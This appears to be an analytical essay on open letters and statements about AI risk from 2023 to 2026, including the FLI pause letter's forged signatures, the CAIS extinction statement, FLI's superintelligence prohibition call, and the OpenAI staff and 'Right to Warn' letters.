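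Rivals would also have learned more from Altman's signature than from almost any other. A real one would have been some evidence that OpenAI was willing to stop, and might have made it easier for Google to agree.

The forgeries also cast doubt on the genuine signatures. People working in AI told Gorrell that the list was "basically impossible to vet" and that they "didn't trust any of it", although Musk, Bengio and many other prominent people really had signed.

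### Why people signed

Struckman and Kupiec, two MIT students working on a course project, asked some of the letter's earliest signatories what they wanted. They emailed the first hundred who had public addresses, then nearly every early signatory connected with MIT. Of the 143 people they wrote to, 37 contributed, 21 in conversation and the rest through online forms.

The sample is small and weighted towards MIT and people willing to talk. Most interviewees were experts FLI had invited, so we can learn little from their answers about the thousands who found the form on their own. But the interviews took place in April and May 2023, before anyone knew how the letter would turn out.

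Almost none of the contributors had much hope of a pause when they signed. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that any signatory expected one. The computer scientist Ricardo Baeza-Yates thought the request and the reasons for it were both wrong, but signed because the main signatories gave the letter "a potential for public impact". He was relying on the prominent names being real. Linus Pauling had used early signers' names in the same way.

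Struckman and Kupiec found that the signatories hoped to reach developers, regulators and the public. Some wanted to give developers an excuse for caution. Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, thought a pause unlikely, partly because the companies did not trust one another to keep it, though he did not think they wanted to destroy the world. Others wanted to hurry regulators along or get the public's attention. Joe Kwon, a researcher who works on making models behave predictably, would be happy with new attention to the risks even if the moratorium failed.

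Few shared FLI's emphasis on catastrophe, and most talked more about false information, fraud, lost jobs and the power of a handful of companies. They also disagreed about what should happen next. Perilli did not want OpenAI "to stop doing what it's doing", while the software researcher James Koppel thought that no system more powerful than GPT-4 was safe to develop. Koppel argued that even a 1 percent chance of wiping out humanity was enough reason not to go ahead.

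All of them agreed that AI was moving too fast, but a company could infer little else from their signatures. The disagreement included people whose names FLI could publicise. Vice quotes Mostaque, one of the few heads of an AI company to sign, as saying that a six-month pause was probably not "the best idea".

### Researchers who objected to the citations

Some of the letter's angriest critics were researchers whose work it cited but who had not signed it. FLI cited 12 pieces of research in the letter, and four of the cited researchers complained to Reuters or on Twitter. Three of them, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, co-wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models. FLI cites that paper first for the sentence "AI systems with human-competitive intelligence can pose profound risks to society and humanity".

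Bender replied that the risks in the paper concern concentrated power, oppression, and damage to the environment and to the supply of reliable information, and "have never been about 'too powerful AI'". Gebru thought it ironic that FLI wanted to pause anything more powerful than GPT-4 but did not deal with the many concerns about GPT-4 itself. The fourth critic, Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut, had argued in a 2022 paper that existing AI could already worsen threats such as nuclear war and climate change without having human-level intelligence.

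Tegmark replied that when FLI cited someone, it claimed only that they would endorse that one sentence, not the whole letter. This rule is reasonable, but it does not answer Bender, who objected to the sentence itself. FLI could have avoided the quarrel by citing the paper for the harms it describes, or by showing the researchers the draft. Other cited researchers had no complaint. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation, told Reuters that it was sensible to consider unlikely events with devastating consequences.

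The quarrel over the letter probably hurt it more among AI researchers than among the public. It split people who all wanted tighter control of AI companies. Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, wanted laws on where companies could use language models, and more openness about their training data. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, feared that exaggerating AI's abilities would lead companies to restrict access to their models, making it harder for outsiders to address the risks. A company that wanted to ignore the letter could cite critics who had no stake in its profits.

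### Why no lab stopped

OpenAI did not immediately respond when Reuters asked for comment, and no lab announced a pause. Altman later objected that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". That was a fair criticism, but it may not have been the main reason for refusing. At the end of May he signed a one-sentence statement that AI might cause human extinction, but the statement did not ask OpenAI to stop anything. Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) pointed out that the statement's 22 words left little room for more nuance than the first letter had.

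OpenAI did hold back on GPT-5. In May 2023 Altman told the US Senate, "We are not currently training what will be GPT-5", and said the company had no plans to do so in the next six months. The psychologist Gary Marcus, who had signed the letter, noted that GPT-5 was practically the only thing the letter had proposed to pause. Marcus (2023) guessed in *Six months after the Pause letter, AI is still erratic* that OpenAI had run early tests and decided the model would not be good enough to justify the cost.

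Altman gave the Senate no reason for OpenAI's pause, so the letter could have had some influence. But the pause did not meet FLI's request, because outsiders could not verify it, OpenAI could end it at any time, and it did not commit any other company. A rival that heard the testimony would have had as much reason to speed up as to slow down.

Six months after the letter, Tegmark told Semafor that the companies' refusal was no surprise, because he was "never expecting there to actually be an immediate pause". *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact* (Albergotti, 2023) reports his explanation that many people were anxious about AI but afraid of sounding like Luddites, and that the letter's main aim was to make them feel safe discussing whether to slow down.

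Once its demand had failed, FLI had an obvious motive to remember a more modest aim. In March, it had written that its "central hope" was for the racing companies to pause and coordinate. But FLI could hope for a pause without expecting one, and the signatories interviewed that spring did not expect one either. Olle Häggström, a mathematical statistician who signed the letter, later said that the signatories had proposed the pause "for concreteness, to get the discussion going".

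If that was the strategy, its drawback was that a company loses little by refusing when it knows the signatories do not expect it to comply. The fallback of a government moratorium added little pressure because FLI could not make governments impose one, and one forum reader called the threat "a bit empty".

Hendrycks blamed the failure on competition. In Analytics India Magazine's *No, the Infamous 6-Month AI Pause Letter Wasn't a Failure*, he argued that a company that paused would only let its competitors get ahead, with the less scrupulous ones gaining most. He cited the labs' history as evidence. Musk helped found OpenAI because Google seemed careless about safety, and some of OpenAI's staff left to found Anthropic because they thought the same of OpenAI. Both new companies ended up racing. Hendrycks concluded that good intentions were not enough and that somebody outside the companies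 should be able to stop them all at once.

FLI wrote in the FAQs that the labs' leaders would probably like a pause but felt pressure from competitors, and that a public commitment by all of them would remove that pressure. The letter therefore asked for the right thing, a joint halt, which is what both companies prefer in a prisoner's dilemma. But it didn't say how to bring one about. It did not propose a meeting, name an inspector or make one company's promise conditional on the others'.

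Rivals also had reason to doubt the motives behind the proposal. OpenAI was ahead at the time, and a forum reader complained that the letter's real request was for OpenAI to give up six months of its lead. FLI thought six months was too short for others to catch up. Some people accused Musk, whose foundation was a major donor to FLI, of trying to slow a competitor. Tegmark called the idea "hilarious" and said Musk had no role in drafting the letter. Musk launched his own AI company, xAI, that July, so his signature was poor evidence that he would stop if others did.

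Nobody from OpenAI had signed when the letter came out, though some staff at Google DeepMind and Microsoft had. The heads of two smaller AI companies, Stability AI and Conjecture, also signed, but those companies had far less to lose from a pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4. More than three years later, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the same obstacle: "no single lab can afford to pull the brake alone."

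### ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the public debate

FLI's supporters say the letter succeeded in another way, by making AI risk a political issue. In its September 2023 press release, FLI claimed to have "kicked off the global conversation about AI risk". It said that since then the European Union had strengthened its draft AI law, Congress had held hearings, the White House had called emergency meetings, and polls had found widespread public concern.

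The letter was not the only cause of these events. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by the following March its competitors were rushing to release rival products. GPT-4 came out two weeks before FLI's letter became public. Hundreds of millions of people would have noticed without the letter that computers could now hold a conversation, and politicians would surely have held hearings on the subject that year anyway.

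Some of the events on FLI's list had begun long before the pause letter. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and FLI was already supporting it before the letter. Future of Life Institute (2024) listed the European Parliament's adoption of the act in March 2024 as part of the year's progress. The letter may have encouraged negotiators to be stricter about general-purpose models, but the order of events cannot show that it did.

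The polls are also weak evidence that the letter changed public opinion. Aguirre, by then FLI's executive director, said that 80 percent of Americans did not trust AI companies to regulate themselves, and Tegmark cited a survey in which two-thirds wanted some kind of pause. To show a change, FLI would need a poll from before the letter that asked the same question, and even then ChatGPT could explain a rise. The letter probably did influence what pollsters asked, because they had little reason to ask about pausing AI until a group of famous people proposed it.

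According to FLI, UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, used the letter to urge governments to act faster on the agency's principles for AI ethics. In the same week, an American advocacy group asked the Federal Trade Commission to stop new GPT releases. FLI mentioned that request too, but the group had probably started preparing it before the letter appeared, since a legal complaint takes longer than a few days to write.

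People with less to gain from saying so also think the letter had some effect. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* credits it with helping to make it normal to express deep fears about AI. Michael Osborne, an Oxford professor of machine learning who signed the letter, noticed that politicians had become more willing to discuss the harms. Marcus gives it "some credit" for the increase in attention but is much less impressed by the results. By September, the United States had bills and voluntary guidelines but no new law, and the big companies still would not disclose what was in their training data.

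FLI claimed credit for a political response but thought much of it inadequate. Aguirre called the voluntary commitments that the White House had arranged "not nearly up to the task". He now placed his hopes in a British summit on AI safety in November, and Axios saw this shift as a subtle change from the original goal.

The attention also had drawbacks. Reid Hoffman, co-founder of the AI company Inflection, accused the letter's writers of "virtue signaling" and said it had hurt their credibility with developers, whose help they would need. He had a commercial interest in avoiding a pause. But Marcus, who had no obvious commercial interest, also mildly regretted signing, because people kept misreading the letter as a call to ban all AI research.

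The letter probably made the debate start sooner and gave people a simple question to argue about, though ChatGPT and GPT-4 had already made a debate very likely. The case that it affected the speed of AI development is much weaker. When FLI published another appeal in 2025, The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* judged that the 2023 letter "had no impact on the pace of the industry".

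### What the false names cost

The forged signatures hurt FLI most in the first few days, when public attention was at its peak. On 1 April, the South Korean newspaper Asia Business Daily ran *'Letter Urging AI Development Halt with Musk Participation'... Controversy over 'Fake Signatures'*, which cited The Guardian and reported the forged Xi and LeCun signatures alongside complaints from researchers the letter had cited. Reporters had limited space for the letter and used some of it on names that FLI could have removed with a few emails. Thousands of genuine signatories also had to wait for their names to appear.

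The effect of the false names seems to have faded quickly. When Albergotti, Marcus and Axios looked back on the letter that September, they wrote about competition, regulation and whether the public had changed its mind, and none of them mentioned the false names. Hoffman complained about the organisers' tone, and Altman had complained about missing detail. Either could have used the forged signatures as an excuse to dismiss the letter, but neither seems to have needed to.

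If FLI had confirmed every name before publishing it, the list would have looked better, and the AI workers who told Gorrell they did not trust it might have taken it more seriously. A few prominent people may have stayed away because of the list's errors, though nobody has reported doing so. But Google and OpenAI would still have been competing, and Bender and her co-authors would still have objected to the letter's citation of their paper.

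A clearer demand might have done more than better-verified signatures. If the letter had proposed a published limit on computing power and named an inspector, Altman could not have complained that it lacked nuance, and each company could have checked whether the others were complying. But the companies would still have needed a reason to agree to the limit, and the signatories had no way to give them one. The Future of Life Institute has since tightened its procedure and now puts every published signature through email verification, filters and a staff review. Those checks would probably have caught the Ja Rule signature, but they would not have given OpenAI a new reason to pause.

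## The 2023 extinction statement and the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence

Sam Altman did not agree to the pause that FLI requested in March 2023, but two months later he and the heads of rival companies signed a one-sentence warning that AI might wipe out humanity. The warning came from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), the non-profit that Dan Hendrycks directs. In October 2025 FLI published a statement that was almost as short but went much further, calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms everyone at nearly all mental tasks. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but the heads of the leading AI companies did not.

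### One sentence in May 2023

The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* calls reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It has no addressee or deadline. Its stated purpose is to make the worst risks easier to discuss and to create common knowledge that more and more experts take them seriously, which required prominent signatories more than a demand.

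The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. It also lists executives from Microsoft, professors from Chinese universities, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists. CIO Dive reported more than 300 signatories, none of them from Amazon or Hugging Face. CAIS noted in the press release that Meta's leaders were also missing.

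The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) said it had verified the signatories of the 2023 statement "through email confirmation or personal contact". Before the launch, it built a system that asked people to confirm from their work email address, and organisers then judged whether each person was prominent enough to list. Some people overlooked the email, so the organisers made it more noticeable. If a confirmation link expires, CAIS asks the signer to try again, citing "maintaining signatory integrity".

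These checks were slow. Around the launch, no new names appeared for a day or more, and one supporter complained that attention would soon fade. They added that most academics would never work with Hinton but could use a list of worried colleagues at their own university. The criticism was fair, because the statement was meant to create common knowledge, and someone helping CAIS conceded that it should perhaps have hired more people. Still, a delay of a few days did less harm than the appearance of Ja Rule's name on the pause letter.

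### Why company heads could sign it

Altman, Hassabis and Amodei could sign the 2023 statement without changing anything their companies planned to do. In the prisoner's dilemma between two AI companies, signing doesn't change the payoffs, so both can sign and keep racing. The signers also made no promise that anyone could accuse them of breaking.

That also means the signatures are weak evidence of how the signers would behave. Executives who would accept a binding limit and executives who would fight it could both endorse the sentence, just as staff can sign a web form about a contract they would never resign over. A text demanding a prohibition would have separated the two groups of executives, because few who opposed a limit would have signed it.

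Signing did carry some risk. Altman was telling customers and legislators that his industry's product might kill everyone, and a regulator could quote him. People tend to believe an admission that hurts the speaker. But a warning can also make a product sound powerful and give its maker a say in the rules. When the companies issued new warnings in September 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety*, an Associated Press story on Global News, raised the question of what they had to gain.

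The executives' motives matter less in judging the warning, because Hinton and Bengio also signed it and neither ran an AI company.

### A prohibition with two conditions

FLI's statement, published on 22 October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only once scientists broadly agree that the work can be done "safely and controllably" and there is "strong public buy-in". Like the CAIS statement, it names no addressee, so it is unclear whether governments or the companies should impose the prohibition.

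The definition of superintelligence also varies. The Future of Life Institute (FLI)'s *Statement on Superintelligence* refers to AI that outperforms all humans at "essentially all cognitive tasks". Hardin (2026) wrote "most cognitive tasks" in the launch announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. An AI could meet the second definition years before the first, so a regulator would need to know which one FLI meant.

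The signatories came from across American politics and beyond. They included Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, as well as evangelical leaders, Prince Harry and a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* also lists eight Nobel laureates, seven former members of Congress, and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

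Particle News named one of those researchers, Leo Gao of OpenAI, and reported that no top executives of the leading companies had signed. It also reported that, according to FLI, OpenAI had subpoenaed the institute and its president. Relations between the two were clearly poor, though the subpoenas may have been unrelated to the statement.

Prominent supporters described the demand differently. The computer scientist Stuart Russell called it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. In the same announcement, FLI's president, Max Tegmark, said that experts "want to ban it". Under Russell's reading, a company could go ahead once it had shown that its system was safe, but FLI's second condition would still require it to wait if the public objected.

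FLI published a national American poll with the statement. In it, 73 percent wanted robust regulation, 64 percent thought superintelligence should wait until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, and 5 percent supported the current unregulated development. When Tegmark said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", he counted as opponents both the 64 percent and the roughly three in ten people who gave some other answer or none.

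The 64 percent also combines people who think superhuman AI should never be developed with people who would accept it once it is safe. This comes from a fuller version of the result, which a reader quoted beneath a forum post by plex (2025), *Statement on Superintelligence*.

### How FLI checks names

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) now publishes its rules for checking signatures. It says every published name goes through email verification, filters for spam and duplicates, and a review by a member of its vetting team. Some names also carry a "verified" mark, which means either that FLI has been in direct contact with the person or that the person has publicly declared that they signed and FLI links to the declaration. Readers can check the linked declarations but have to take FLI's word for direct contact.

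The same notice accompanies at least three of FLI's older lists of names:

- the Future of Life Institute's 2015 letter on research priorities for AI;
- the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2016);
- a 2015 letter on AI and the economy, which the Future of Life Institute also hosts.

Its wording is the same on each list, so it is probably standard text for the whole website. It does not show that anyone carried out all these checks when the letters first appeared.

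The superintelligence statement has a separate website, where signers help check one another. They can link a social media account to their entry and judge whether other people's entries look genuine. One algorithm uses these judgements to estimate which signers are real, and another uses signers' opinions to list the most notable names first. Automatic filters remove obvious fakes. The number of checkers grows with the number of signers, which solves the problem CAIS had. But most checkers have never met the people they are judging, and a group of fake accounts could vouch for one another.

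The campaign group Ekō also ran the petition on its own site. plex thought this version involved less checking and protected signers' privacy. FLI confirms that the total includes 5,000 signatures from Ekō.

### What the total shows

The published totals don't agree with one another:

| Date | Signatures | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 22 October 2025 | more than 15,000 | Future of Life Institute |
| Late October 2025 | more than 50,000 | Center for AI Safety |
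| End of October 2025 | almost 65,000 | Future of Life Institute |
| February 2026 | 134,015 | Future of Life Institute |
| June 2026 | 134,015 | Future of Life Institute |
| July 2026 | 71,390 | Future of Life Institute |

FLI doesn't explain the difference of more than 62,000. FLI may have deleted names, or the higher figure may include signatures from other petitions. The July figure of 71,390 may also be out of date, since it is about the total one would expect for early November 2025, soon after the count approached 65,000. The higher figure didn't change from February to June, so it probably wasn't a live count either.

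Either total would make this the Future of Life Institute's (FLI's) most-signed letter. The next largest count in *FLI Open Letters* is 34,378, for the autonomous weapons letter. FLI can therefore reach many people who are willing to sign, and those people may be useful in later campaigns, as Daniel Carpenter argued about paper petitions.

It shows much less about public opinion. If the poll is right, around 170 million American adults think superintelligence should at least be delayed. Even the higher signature total, which includes people from other countries, is less than a thousandth of that. The poll is better evidence of the idea's popularity, despite Tegmark's arithmetic.

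A "verified" mark on one of FLI's lists is good evidence that the person named agreed to sign, which makes it useful for the famous names that pranksters like to forge. It doesn't show that the person has studied the subject or would give anything up for the cause. An unmarked name has passed weaker checks but may still be genuine.

### Agreement on a minimum, or a stronger demand

FLI's 2025 call collected hundreds of times as many names as CAIS's 2023 statement, even though it asked for far more. The comparison is rough, because CAIS listed only prominent people while FLI let anyone sign. Still, CAIS itself described FLI's signatories as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. FLI's support was broader in almost every way, but it did not include the executives who had signed the CAIS statement and would have to obey a prohibition.

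People who value agreement on a minimum can argue that those executives' signatures made the warning harder to dismiss. After May 2023, anyone a company accused of scaremongering could reply that the head of OpenAI had signed the same warning. Legislators who wanted safety rules could spend less time proving that serious people were worried and more on the rules.

The policy analyst Dean Ball and others objected on X that the 2025 statement didn't explain how a moratorium would work and that enforcing one would be difficult. Scott Alexander and others replied that statements of consensus motivate people to work out the details. At least one technical report has since cited the statement and described what a prohibition could involve. That supports Alexander's argument a little, though the researchers might have written the report anyway.

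The main objection to a weak text is that companies can sign it and carry on as before. After the May 2023 statement, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic kept building more capable models without breaking their word. An executive could also use the signature as a defence, telling critics that the company shared their concern. A company that refuses to sign a stronger text at least reveals its position to the public. By July 2026 Amodei was willing to sign a statement, described by Fortune, asking for government help with the tools for a slowdown, though some critics found that text too soft as well.

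But signing a stronger demand does not necessarily require a greater sacrifice. Steve Bannon and Prince Harry do not build AI, so they would lose nothing directly from a prohibition. Leo Gao, by contrast, publicly opposed one of OpenAI's goals while working there. OpenAI would learn more about its staff from a short list of people in Gao's position than from another 50,000 names from the public.

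Organisers may be able to start with a minimal statement and make a stronger demand later. In 2026 CAIS moved to a much stronger demand with Team Human's *#TeamHuman* campaign, which calls for "a global slowdown through international agreements". YouTube creators with more than 300 million subscribers between them lead the campaign. CAIS promises to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels. It also asks signers for a postal code so that it can send each signature to the signer's own representative, which should make the names more useful to a politician than an unsorted list. Nobody has shown that the 2023 statement made this campaign easier, but Hendrycks can now say that the companies' own leaders have acknowledged the danger.

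### Organisations as signatories

In March 2026 FLI and its allies tried to attract a broad coalition with a long list of specific demands. Hardin (2026) reported in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* that they wrote the Pro-Human AI Declaration over several in-person workshops and ratified it in New Orleans. Its 33 principles include labels on chatbots, no legal personhood for AI and criminal liability for executives responsible for certain serious harms. The declaration also repeats the call to prohibit superintelligence.

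The declaration relies mainly on the support of organisations, including the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the conservative Institute for Family Studies and the consumer group Public Citizen. Such organisations have staff, members and political contacts, and unions can bargain with employers over how they use AI. Their endorsements are also easy to check, because anyone can ring the head office. The list doesn't show who approved each endorsement or whether the members agree with it.

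In September, the front page of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) displayed the logos of 42 organisations. The full list of roughly 310 entries, on the same page as the Future of Life Institute's *Americans Overwhelmingly Support Pro-Human Principles on AI* (2026), is much less impressive. It includes "Self", "Business and Academic Researcher", several people's names and a travel business called Travel By Crystal. More than a dozen entries appear twice, among them "Humanity", so FLI's duplicate filter either did not cover this list or did not work. A Brazilian university also appears twice, probably because two employees each entered its name.

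The teachers' union's support is still real. But anyone who promotes the total of 310 organisations invites reporters to find Travel By Crystal among them, just as reporters found Mickey Mouse on Bill Ripple's long list. Citing only the 42 logos would have been safer.

The declaration's 33 principles also make it harder for readers to know what a signer accepts. One supporter, the Project Liberty Institute, published a note beside its name saying that it strongly supported the declaration's vision but that some provisions, including those on liability, needed more detail. Moshe Vardi, who had signed the pause letter despite disagreeing with almost every line, also endorsed the declaration. A similar note would have been useful both times.

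FLI again published a poll, this time of 1,004 likely voters. Sixty-nine percent agreed with prohibiting superintelligence until the two conditions are met, and 9 percent disagreed. The earlier figure was 64 percent, but the margin of error was 4.7 points and the two polls asked different questions, so the difference is not good evidence that support rose. FLI also reported that 80 percent preferred an approach in which AI serves people and society protects children over one in which AI moves fast and markets decide what works. Neither description mentioned possible drawbacks of slower progress, such as a later cure for a disease, so the choice was easier than the one a legislator would face.

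FLI also backed the message with an advertising campaign of up to $8 million in five states. That spending is far better evidence of its commitment than a long list of names, and the ads reach voters who will never read the declaration.

### The companies' position by late 2026

OpenAI's Altman and Anthropic's Amodei hadn't signed the 2025 statement. Within a year, in September 2026, they agreed that AI development needed to slow down, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, called the agreement rare but warned that other forces were still pushing for acceleration.

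At the end of that month, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes it as a set of voluntary safety commitments and notes that the accord's title uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. The companies did not accept FLI's prohibition by signing it. One of the six was Meta, whose leaders had not signed the 2023 statement. In November, Meta's chief said that superintelligence "is arriving" (Common Dreams, *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, 2026).

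Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reported that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, then proposed that AI labs agree on limits to how intelligent their systems become, with safeguards in place before each increase. The next day, Euronews' *OpenAI and Anthropic call for limits on super intelligent AI* (2026) reported that both companies wanted limits.

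FLI's statement probably deserves little credit for this. The executives ignored it in October 2025 and changed their language about eleven months later, after the July appeal by AI lab employees. The statement may have made a halt easier to discuss, but so did other campaigns, and the companies had their own reasons for wanting a say in the rules.

OpenAI's proposal also differs from FLI's in who would decide. Altman and Brockman want the labs to agree on the limits, and development could continue one step at a time. FLI would stop development until scientists and the public were satisfied. A company could support OpenAI's proposal for years without halting anything, because the limits would take effect only once its rivals agreed.

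In September, FLI's policy director responded to a joint statement by heads of state with *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026), which called for immediate limits on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more capable AI. This demand is closer to Paul Berg's narrow list of 1974 than a ban on superintelligence is, because companies could restrict this practice now, before anyone agrees on what counts as superintelligence.

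## Three letters about OpenAI, 2023 to 2025

OpenAI could sign or ignore the statements from CAIS and FLI without changing its plans. Two letters from people closer to the company put it under pressure. In November 2023, nearly all its staff threatened to leave unless the board brought back Sam Altman, whom it had just fired, and he returned the next night. In April 2025, former staff and outside experts asked two state attorneys general to stop a restructuring that would have ended the non-profit parent's control of OpenAI, and the parent kept some of its powers. *A Right to Warn*, a letter from June 2024, achieved much less. Its 13 signers asked AI companies to let employees speak about risks, but they had no way to make any company agree.

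### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI was a charity whose board controlled a commercial subsidiary. Microsoft had invested $13 billion in the subsidiary but had no seat on the board, so a few directors could dismiss the chief executive without asking the investors.

- On Friday 17 November the board fired Altman. It said he had not been candid with it, without saying how, and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive.
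- On Saturday Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, pitched a new AI company to investors. Fortune (2023) relayed a Forbes report that existing investors planned to join Microsoft in threatening lawsuits and withholding computing power.
- On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming platform Twitch. By the next morning Altman had agreed to start an AI project at Microsoft.
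- On Monday a staff letter circulated. By the end of the day 747 of 770 employees had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023).
- On Tuesday the remaining directors were still holding out, but late that night they gave Altman his job back.

The staff told the directors, "you are incapable of overseeing OpenAI" (quoted in InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter*). They wanted the whole board to resign and reinstate Altman. Murati signed, and so did Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and one of the directors. Hetzner and Ivanova (2023) reported in *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman* that he "deeply regrets" his part in the firing.

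The signers got most of what they asked for. Most of the old directors left, though Adam D'Angelo was still on the board in 2025.

### Why the threat was believable

Unlike a signature, a threat is more convincing when it is easy to carry out, and Microsoft had made it easy for OpenAI's staff to leave. "Microsoft has assured us that there are positions for all OpenAI employees," the staff wrote, as quoted by Gulf News. They could expect to keep their salaries and continue working with their colleagues and Altman.

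The number of signers made leaving even easier. An engineer who resigned alone would have given up a good job and changed nothing. Once nearly everyone had signed, staying became the riskier choice, because anyone who stayed might have almost no colleagues left. *OpenAI Staff Threatens Exodus, Jeopardizing Company’s Future* (khademul746, 2023), apparently a blog's copy of a news report, says the letter was on an internal message board. Employees could presumably watch the total rise there and know that their colleagues could see it too.

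Using an internal board also mostly solved the problem of false names, because outsiders could not easily add names like Mickey Mouse and the directors could compare the list with the payroll.

The directors had the legal right to run OpenAI but could not make anyone work there, and the company would have been worth little without the people who built its models. Even if only a third of the signers had meant to leave, it would still have lost about 250 people.

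The board was also under pressure from investors, and the staff's leverage came partly from Microsoft's job offer. South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* reported that investors were still trying to bring Altman back and that Microsoft had signalled it would not oppose his return. The board had resisted the investors all weekend but gave way about a day after the letter appeared. The timing suggests that pressure from the staff made the board give way, though it might not have been enough without the investors and Microsoft.

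### Money and pressure to sign

Employees had a large financial interest in Altman's return. They were about to sell shares to a group led by the investment firm Thrive Capital, in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. After the firing, three former employees who had planned to sell said they expected the sale to fail or to bring in less (Clark, Holmes and Victor, *OpenAI’s $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing*). Another Fortune (2023) article called the sale "as good as dead" without Altman. *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns*, by Heeter and Clark, reported that the sale was back on after he returned.

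In 2025 a coalition of Californian non-profits and labour groups cited these stakes as the staff's motive for signing. OpenAI replied in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that there was "zero support for that outrageous claim". The share sale is some support for it, because staff who cared only about money would also have signed. But it doesn't prove why anyone signed, and many employees may have sincerely admired Altman.

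The threat may also have been partly a bluff, though the directors could not have tested it without risking the whole company. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023) summarises a Business Insider report that staff did not want to work for Microsoft, which they thought slow and bureaucratic, and feared losing money on their shares.

Some employees also told Business Insider that they had felt pressure to sign, according to Wccftech. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher who did not sign, later said the same. If Altman returned, he could easily identify the 23 people who had not signed. This resembles the "covert coercion" that John Ioannidis described among junior academics, except that the person who might take offence was the chief executive.

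When 97 percent of a workforce signs a letter, readers can't tell who admires Altman and who is protecting their shares or career. The signatures also couldn't show that the board was wrong to fire him, because the board had not told staff what he had supposedly been less than candid about. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) describes memos that Sutskever and others wrote and some directors saw, which the New Yorker called a record of "alleged deceptions and manipulations". The signatures were good evidence only that the company might collapse, but that was enough for the signers' purpose.

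*Open letters can't slow AI's juggernaut* (Axios, 2024) is dismissive of open letters except for the staff letter, which it says "did get results". But the letter's signers were on the same side as their managers and their company's largest investor. Employees who oppose something their managers want, as some at OpenAI did over military use in 2026, can't count on a rival offering to hire them all.

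### Thirteen signers of *A Right to Warn*

The people at OpenAI who worried most about advanced AI lost influence after Altman's return. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance there until April 2024, told Goldman (*Exodus at OpenAI*, 2024) that the removal of three safety-minded directors had "sealed the deal". On 4 June 2024, he and 12 others published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of the 13 signatories were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two came from Google DeepMind.

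Seven signers gave their names and six did not. All four signers still employed by OpenAI were anonymous, and the one current employee who gave a name, Neel Nanda, worked at Google DeepMind. The anonymity was consistent with their complaint that employees feared retaliation, but readers had to trust the named signers that the other six existed, since the organisers did not explain how they had checked. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter, which helped publicise it but did not establish who the six were.

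The signers argued that companies know much more than governments about the risks of their systems, so employees are among the few people who can hold them to account. Ordinary whistleblower law offers little help, because it mainly protects people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks from AI involve nothing illegal. They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish critics by interfering with money they have already earned.
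2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
3. It will let current and former staff raise such concerns in public, provided that they protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The last two principles depend on a distinction between trade secrets and confidential information, which one signer, Saunders, explained in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*. A trade secret would help another organisation copy a system. Confidential information is broader, and includes internal discussions and details of safety measures that give nobody a competitive advantage. The signers wanted employees to be able to reveal, for example, that a safety test had failed, without revealing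 how to build the model.

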